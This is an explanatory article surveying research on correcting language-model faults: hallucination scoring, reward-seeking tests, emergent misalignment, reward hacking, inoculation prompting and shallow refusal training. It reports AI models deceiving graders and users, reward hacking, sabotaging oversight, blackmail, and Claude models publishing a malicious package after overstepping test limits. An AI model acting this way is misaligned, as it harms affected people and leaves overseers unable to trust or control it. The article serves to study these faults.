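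The habit of guessing begins in pretraining. No pattern in the data lets a model work out a stranger's birthday, so the model can only memorise it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the data is correct. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages that answer.

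If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model with probability *q* of being right scores *q* on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than an honest "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

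*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. "I don't know" still scores 0, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost for an error | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
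| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

The first row shows the usual scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its rubric could still rank that response below a fair answer with made-up details.

The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each error loses a point, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04. A penalty of 0.05 points per error is enough to put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

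Benchmark scores influence models indirectly, because developers use them to decide which models and methods to keep. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But reinforcement learning on questions with known answers commonly uses the same 1-or-0 score as its reward, and training then directly adjusts the weights to raise that score.

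*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the choice of methods. The researchers put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who ranked methods by accuracy would have rejected this one. The researchers suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, because some errors do more harm than others. For example, making up the load limit of a lift does more harm than making up what an acronym stands for.

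### Teaching a model when not to answer

*KARL* (2026) found that an obvious way to penalize errors, scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, can lead a model to abstain on every question. Early in training, a batch of the model's answers to one question often contains only errors and abstentions. Abstaining scores above average in every such batch, so training keeps making it more likely, and the model stops answering before it has found the correct answers it could have learned to give.

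This outcome isn't inevitable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed reward trains a single level of caution into the weights, and a doctor may want a more cautious model than someone playing a quiz game.

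*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train one model for all thresholds. Each training prompt states a threshold, and the reward uses the matching penalty. But the model's hallucination rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a routine step of the training method as a likely reason.

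That method, GRPO, subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the batch's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a batch has two correct and two wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the pushes are also 1, 1, −1 and −1. At a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are 1, 1, −9 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the pushes are again 1, 1, −1 and −1. The division has removed the difference between a small penalty and a large one. Only batches that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve any of that difference, and these were rare.

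He and colleagues left out the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating the training, they also scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly later. The scaling applies equally to gains and losses, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights then learned to follow the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When prompted to answer everything, the model did almost as well as one with ordinary training.

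The average accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% requested in the prompt, and the model did worse on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, where the model knew fewer than 5% of the answers, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level, compared with 39 points after ordinary training. A penalty can teach a model to act on its doubts, but it helps little if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

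OpenAI applied the same idea to tasks when it trained GPT-5. It gave the reasoning model jobs that were partly or wholly impossible, such as web research with a broken browser, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In tests, the model gave deceptive answers much less often than the earlier model o3. The rate fell from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, from 87% to 9% on questions about a missing image, and from 47% to 17% on programming tasks with a hidden obstacle.

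### Judges who can be persuaded

In all of these cases, someone could say what the right score should have been. The problem is harder when the judge can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

Suppose people approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 60% of persuasive wrong answers. A model that gives correct answers half the time and clumsy wrong answers the other half gets 55% approval. If training makes its wrong answers persuasive, approval rises to 75% even though the model is still right only half the time. A developer who tracks approval would see a large improvement.

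*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect reward raised people's approval of the answers, but also the false positive rate, or how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct. To test whether the imperfect reward caused this, the researchers repeated the training with an "oracle" reward based on whether each answer was actually correct. People then judged the model's answers to 160 questions chosen at random from the study's 250. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect reward.

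In question answering, the oracle rewarded only the final answer, so the model didn't learn to explain itself well, and people often marked its answers "unsure". In programming, people became more confident in their judgements, and their confidence better predicted whether the code was correct. This comparison suggests that the models misled people mainly because training rewarded them for it, and that better judges would help.

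For most questions, no oracle exists, but a judge can get help from another model. To check GPT-5's long factual answers, OpenAI had o3 list every claim in an answer and look the claims up on the web in groups of ten. For answers to real ChatGPT conversations, it used a similar grader, whose verdicts matched those of human checkers on the same claims 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. This kind of check works for facts that can be looked up, such as dates and names, but not for whether advice is wise.

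Experts are harder to fool in their own field, but they are slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of answers, so a developer may have to reserve experts for checking the automatic graders and trying out finished models. The GPT-4o episode is a reason to listen to experts when their judgment conflicts with the metrics.

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each independently miss one fault in five, they both miss only one in 25. If they miss the same faults, the second judge adds nothing. OpenAI's thumbs reward and its A/B test had this weakness, and a grader built from a model much like the one in training may have it too.

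### Does the model aim at the grader?

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. It would then behave well wherever it expected good behaviour to earn a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a model late in training is asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt reveals that the grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

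That model wrote out its reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same thing in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test without ever mentioning the reward. Written reasoning is therefore a poor way to measure how common this behavior is. Statements in a prompt about what the grader rewards aren't reliable either, because a model may not believe them.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore use fine-tuning to change what the model takes to be true. They train one copy on invented papers, news articles and textbooks according to which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

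grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The documents need to mention both parties. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might use more comprehensions because it assumed that users wanted them too, or because it had read so much about them.

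Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of o3 from a training run meant only to improve capabilities. The grader gap grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership.

They then tested honesty in the same way. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete the task without that tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. One copy had learned from its documents that graders reward finishing the task by any means, and the other that they reward honesty. The choice of documents strongly affected the late version's honesty but hardly affected the early version's.

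To check that the gap measures what it should, the team tested models whose habits they already knew. One was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit errors in how its work was scored. Its grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap grew much less in Kimi K2.5, which had picked up the habit less strongly. The team also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

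The results don't show how much the released o3 sought reward, because the versions tested had no safety training. The method also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Reward-seeking is particularly hard to correct by feedback, because penalising the visible signs of a fault can remove only the signs. Like the telephone assistant's two rules, a reward-seeking model and an honest one may earn identical rewards while a grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may then change only what the model believes the grader rewards. They recommend testing for reward-seeking at intermediate points in training as well as in the finished model.

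## Why do corrections spread too far or not far enough?

When the programmer deleted `[1:]` from the averaging program, only the results of that function could change. A training update isn't confined in this way, because the same weights help answer questions about medicine, law and Python. Changing them for one prompt also changes the answers to others. The training data specifies the desired output only for the prompts it contains, so nobody chooses how the answers to other prompts change.

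### One update, three prompts

Suppose a network decides whether to refuse a request by adding up three weighted features: whether the request is a how-to question, whether it concerns something illegal, and whether it is a command to a device. A developer trains the network to refuse "How do I break into my neighbour's flat?" The first two features are active at strength 1, so the update raises both weights by 1.

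| Prompt | How-to | Illegal | Device command | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I break into my neighbour's flat? | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| How do I bake bread? | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unlock the door of flat 12 (the neighbour's) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The update makes the network more likely to refuse a question about bread. But if the network runs a smart-home system, it is exactly as likely as before to open the neighbour's door, because it treats the request as a routine command and the update didn't change the weight for commands.

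In a network of any size, a small update changes the score *s* on another prompt by roughly

step size × push × [∇*s*(trained prompt) · ∇*s*(other prompt)]

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. For the bread question, that gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 1. GradSim, the simple data attribution method, compares gradients in much the same way to trace a fault to its training examples. People tend to judge similarity by subject, but two prompts can also have similar gradients because of their format, tone or the kind of character who seems to be speaking.

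### Harmful answers from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

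The original study had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second dataset contained the same insecure code, the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. In the original data, the assistant was also harming users without their knowledge.

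The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-cited 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team picked because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field at a time, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

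### A character learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, then looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features much as the transcoder behind attribution graphs does, and obtained 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They added each of these features in turn to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour.

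The strongest feature, "toxic persona," activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

According to the researchers, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely in all 6,000 examples at once, so gradient descent can easily reduce the error this way. But that character also behaves badly on other subjects. The goblins in ChatGPT, which spread beyond the Nerdy personality, may be a harmless case of a similar effect.

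The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward contains far less information than a written answer, which suggests that training strengthened something the model already had.

Later studies support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding one of these features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that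 they are a by-product of that training.

The kind of misbehavior depended on the training data, so a single evil character is too simple an explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave users more harmful recommendations.

### How little retraining reversed it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

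Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs hold when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They asked the same unrelated questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, normal prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chat answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good chat answers | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
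| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | near zero | 0.41% |

Retraining on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in from the start, but some misbehavior remained even after 10,000 good answers. The mixed models are more worrying for developers because bad examples in real training data are usually scattered among good ones. A mixed model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in more than a fifth of its answers when the format changes.

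The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

### Which models are susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less reliable in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

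The misalignment also became measurable only after the models had learned, on average, 93% of the task, which was writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of 40, so a developer would have to test for misalignment throughout training to know when to stop.

A larger comparison found no clear link with model size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

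shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For instance, a rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B's figure may be so low because the team trained small adapters instead of the full weights, and in that model the adapters changed the attention layers in only 16 of 64 blocks.

Domingues and colleagues also show that a single misalignment score can leave out large differences in specific kinds of misbehaviour. Gemma 4 31B's average shift was only 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. The team trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

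### Losing other abilities

Useful training can also spread too far. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 1,000 transcripts of AI agents fixing software. The model then solved 59 of 89 software problems, up from 54, but its scores fell on several benchmarks that the training wasn't meant to affect, a loss researchers call forgetting.

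Penalising the new model for departing from the old one's predictions didn't prevent the losses. Under this penalty, if the old model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 20% and the penalty has the same weight as the example, the training target is 60% instead of 100%. Limiting the size of each update kept the new model closest to the old one, but the new model also learned the least.

Li and colleagues had more success by varying how hard they trained on each step of a transcript. They showed the old model the agent's next action as a hint and measured how much more likely this made the text of that step. They trained strongly on the step if the increase was large, and otherwise kept the new model closer to the old one. The trained model still solved 59 problems and lost less performance on other tasks, though on another Qwen model the method reduced the gain on the main task.

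Average scores can also hide correct answers that turn wrong, which programmers call regressions. An increase from 54 to 59 could mean five problems gained and none lost, or 20 gained and 15 lost. Another method in the study, which trained hardest on tokens to which the model already gave high probability, reduced the total to 40. The model trained this way failed at least 14 problems that the original had solved, though some of those failures may be due to chance, because the model's answers vary between attempts. The hammer repair for the robot also broke some scenes that had worked. To find regressions, a developer has to compare old and new answers one by one, preferably with several attempts at each problem.

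### A repair that stopped at chats

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it does this in realistic training.

The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in invented documents that it trained on or in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where the cheats worked, which Anthropic had also used to train real models. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

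Ordinary feedback training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is the opposite of the problem in emergent misalignment. Chat training rewards "behave well" and "behave well in chats" equally, as happened with the telephone assistant's two rules. Claude Opus 4's blackmail fits the same pattern, since its training in good behaviour had also consisted mostly of chats.

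Other researchers have reproduced the spread from cheating only in part. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. Of the models already trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes, both Olmo models learned to cheat reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

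The cheating Olmo models had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%, but most of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One model did so 65% of the time, but its rates on the other tests with reported figures were 5.5% or lower. In two of the four models, training on the documents had already raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so cheating isn't the only possible cause of their misalignment. Anthropic had not seen this earlier rise in its own model.

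Wang and colleagues also found that a model they trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Permission to take the shortcut

The best way to stop reward hacking from spreading is to prevent it, but developers don't find every loophole. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production training.

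Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on fine-tuning with flawed examples. In one experiment, every example answer cheated by returning the value that a visible test expected. The researchers added an instruction to cheat to the training prompts, such as a request for code that would pass only the visible test. The trained model then cheated less on normal prompts than a model trained without the instruction, and with two of the four wordings it solved more problems than it had before training. Apparently, it had learned from the examples to follow instructions and write proper code without also learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse.

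The update rule for example answers suggests why. The push towards an answer is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to it. If a model would cheat 10% of the time on a normal prompt and 80% of the time when the prompt permits cheating, the permission reduces the push towards cheating from 0.9 to 0.2. What the model does learn can also depend on the instruction, which is absent later. If so, instructions that bring out more cheating before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found moderate to strong correlations of this kind in four of the five cases they tested.

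In reinforcement learning, the reward still encourages cheating when the model has permission to cheat, but the permission changes what kind of assistant would do it. A model that cheats against its instructions is acting like a dishonest character, but with permission it is doing as it was told. The control dataset in which users requested insecure code for a class worked similarly.

A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that adding a single system prompt reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the prompt cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to about 3%.

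Permission has several costs:

- The model must already be able to produce the unwanted behaviour when told to. The method works poorly if the model refuses or lacks the ability.
- In reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to try more shortcuts.
- It can weaken wanted habits along with unwanted ones.
- The instruction, or something that resembles it, can become a trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated the last problem with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as a historical dictator in response to a certain format. When trained without permission to do this, the model claimed that identity 31% of the time. They then trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time. When they put the training prompt back, the rate rose to nearly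 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the identity back in a substantial share of answers.

Such triggers are weaker when the model trains on answers it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the original instruction produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers after training on the model's own text and in 21.6% after training on another model's text.

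Riché and colleagues replace written permission with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach these weights while the model learns its task, then remove them. This worked even for behaviour that a prompt couldn't bring out, and it left fewer and weaker triggers. But the version that suppressed unwanted behaviour best also lost more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation prompting did.

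### Known faults in a new setting

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

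Anthropic's assessment faulted the model for biased reasoning, in which it explained away evidence that the systems were real, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials without permission.

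Earlier corrections hadn't covered the conditions of these incidents. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted area. The faults also hadn't declined steadily from model to model. Anthropic measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4, while the later Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.6.

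Anthropic's decision to leave a few exercises out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed to the setback. In these exercises, an obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the exercises and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

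A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it on a wider range of such exercises. Its average score fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This doesn't fully explain the fault, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes in recent models, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it consistently. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

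Newer models still showed the fault, but less often. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake, so it is hard to predict what they would do in a real one.

Anthropic also simulated another company's security incident to see whether models would repeat the attack. Eight ordinary Claude models never did, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did in 38% of runs.

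### What predicts how far a correction reaches

Varied training contexts seem to help. Anthropic's wider range of impossible tasks reduced biased reasoning in scenarios outside the training. More varied feedback training was also one of the remedies that worked in the November 2025 study. Variety eliminates some narrow rules, such as "behave well in chats", that would otherwise earn the same reward.

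Stated reasons can help too. In *Teaching Claude why*, training Claude on thoughtful advice to users improved its behaviour in very different situations. But Anthropic did not know beforehand which kinds of training would work beyond the scenarios where it had caught bad behaviour.

Similarity between training and use in the network's internal representations also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before harmful fine-tuning, and could predict from these alone how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning often shifted activations in similar directions on training and test prompts.

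A shift inside the network can also be an early warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose as the share of bad examples grew.

These signs don't yet give a reliable forecast. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples that encouraged it to agree with users' answers to maths problems. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

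More bad data doesn't always make a model more misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in the Python format, what it would wish for. As they raised the share of insecure code in its training data, misaligned answers to this question became more common and then less common. The difference held across six training runs at each of three mixtures.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, then asked them unrelated questions in prompts that mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

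## Does a corrected fault leave the network, and how would anyone know?

After deleting `[1:]` from the averaging program, the programmer could open the file and see that the defect was gone. No one can check a corrected network this way. Whatever produced the fault may be gone, which is removal, or it may still be in the network but no longer show, which is suppression. The network can give the same answers to every test prompt in either case.

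### A test for removal

To try to tell suppression from removal, researchers can train the behaviour back in and check whether this takes less training than teaching it to a network that never had it. Suppose a network that has never seen French needs 10,000 training steps to write it, and a network that fine-tuning has stopped from writing French needs 50. The second network must have kept most of its French. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats cases in between as a separate grade, in which the knowledge is weaker inside the network but may still be partly recoverable.

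Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran this kind of test on small models that write simple stories. They trained the models to include plot twists and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. With one method, twists remained in 12% of stories, the same share as in a model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the corrected model included twists in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%. Nearly all the study's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from very few stories. But the corrected models' error on stories with twists also fell quickly, to a level that the comparison model never reached.

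In artificial counting tasks, the same team could bring back an old ability by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place.

### Fast suppression, slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, followed the process for much longer and found that the network does eventually lose the ability. They used an artificial grammar so that they knew exactly what the network had learned. Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into two. Each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as a speaker can choose between "thank you" and "many thanks".

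The researchers trained a network with 12.6 million weights on this grammar. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on sequences that used only the other three. Nothing in this fine-tuning penalised the deleted expansions.

The network soon stopped using them. Their share of its output fell from one half to nearly zero, first at the bottom level of the grammar, closest to the tokens, and last at the top. Each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

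Little had changed inside the network. When the researchers replaced one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym, the activations stayed almost identical, so the network still represented the two as equivalent. When a sequence contained deleted rules, the network could also still use them to predict a permitted ending about as well as possible. Both abilities began to fail only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

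Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of weight change. Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, while erasure comes from random differences between batches of examples. If each step moves a weight by 0.01 in the same direction, the weight moves by 1 in 100 steps. If the direction is random, that typically takes about 10,000 steps, because most of the movement cancels out. With steps of 0.02, the figures become 50 and 2,500. Doubling the step size should therefore make suppression twice as fast and erasure four times as fast, and the experiments with three step sizes fitted this pattern.

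A further experiment supports the explanation. The team changed the training so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but the network's representation of them still faded on the same schedule.

Waiting for the slow stage is unlikely to be a good way to repair a chatbot, because random drift presumably also wears away useful abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise. Developers can prevent this by holding the weights close to their original values, but that also protects the fault. In the grammar experiments, a strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved the deleted rules for the whole run, although the network stopped using them just as quickly as without it.

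### French in a hundred steps

To check the result on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to tell a coherent French sentence from a shuffled one started to decline only after that.

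Retraining on both languages confirmed the difference. The model recovered its French almost immediately when retrained from step 100, but from step 1,000 onwards it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results. In two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the researchers fine-tuned away certain formatting styles and found the two speeds only in some cases. They did not test reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear where a typical correction of a commercial chatbot falls on this timeline.

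The relearning test also gave a misleading result for the grammar's bottom level. Between the fast and slow stages, the network relearned the rules of the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. But it relearned the bottom level more slowly than a new network did, even while its representation of those rules was intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. This comes from a single run, but it suggests that slow relearning may only mean that the suppression was strong, even though fast relearning does show that something remained.

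### The first words of a refusal

Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing models before and after safety training. Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot". Even a model without safety training usually continues harmlessly after such a phrase, so a model can learn to behave well largely by learning to start with one.

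Feedback does little to train a model beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes an answer that begins harmfully, so the reward has almost no such answers to penalise. Qi and colleagues warn that such a model can look safe in tests before release. Adding training examples that begin with harmful advice and then refuse made the change reach further into the answer.

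Later work qualifies this picture but does not overturn it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can still detect harm deep into an answer. It inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply, and the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. So a model may detect a problem without acting on it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the conversation and make an explicit decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment.

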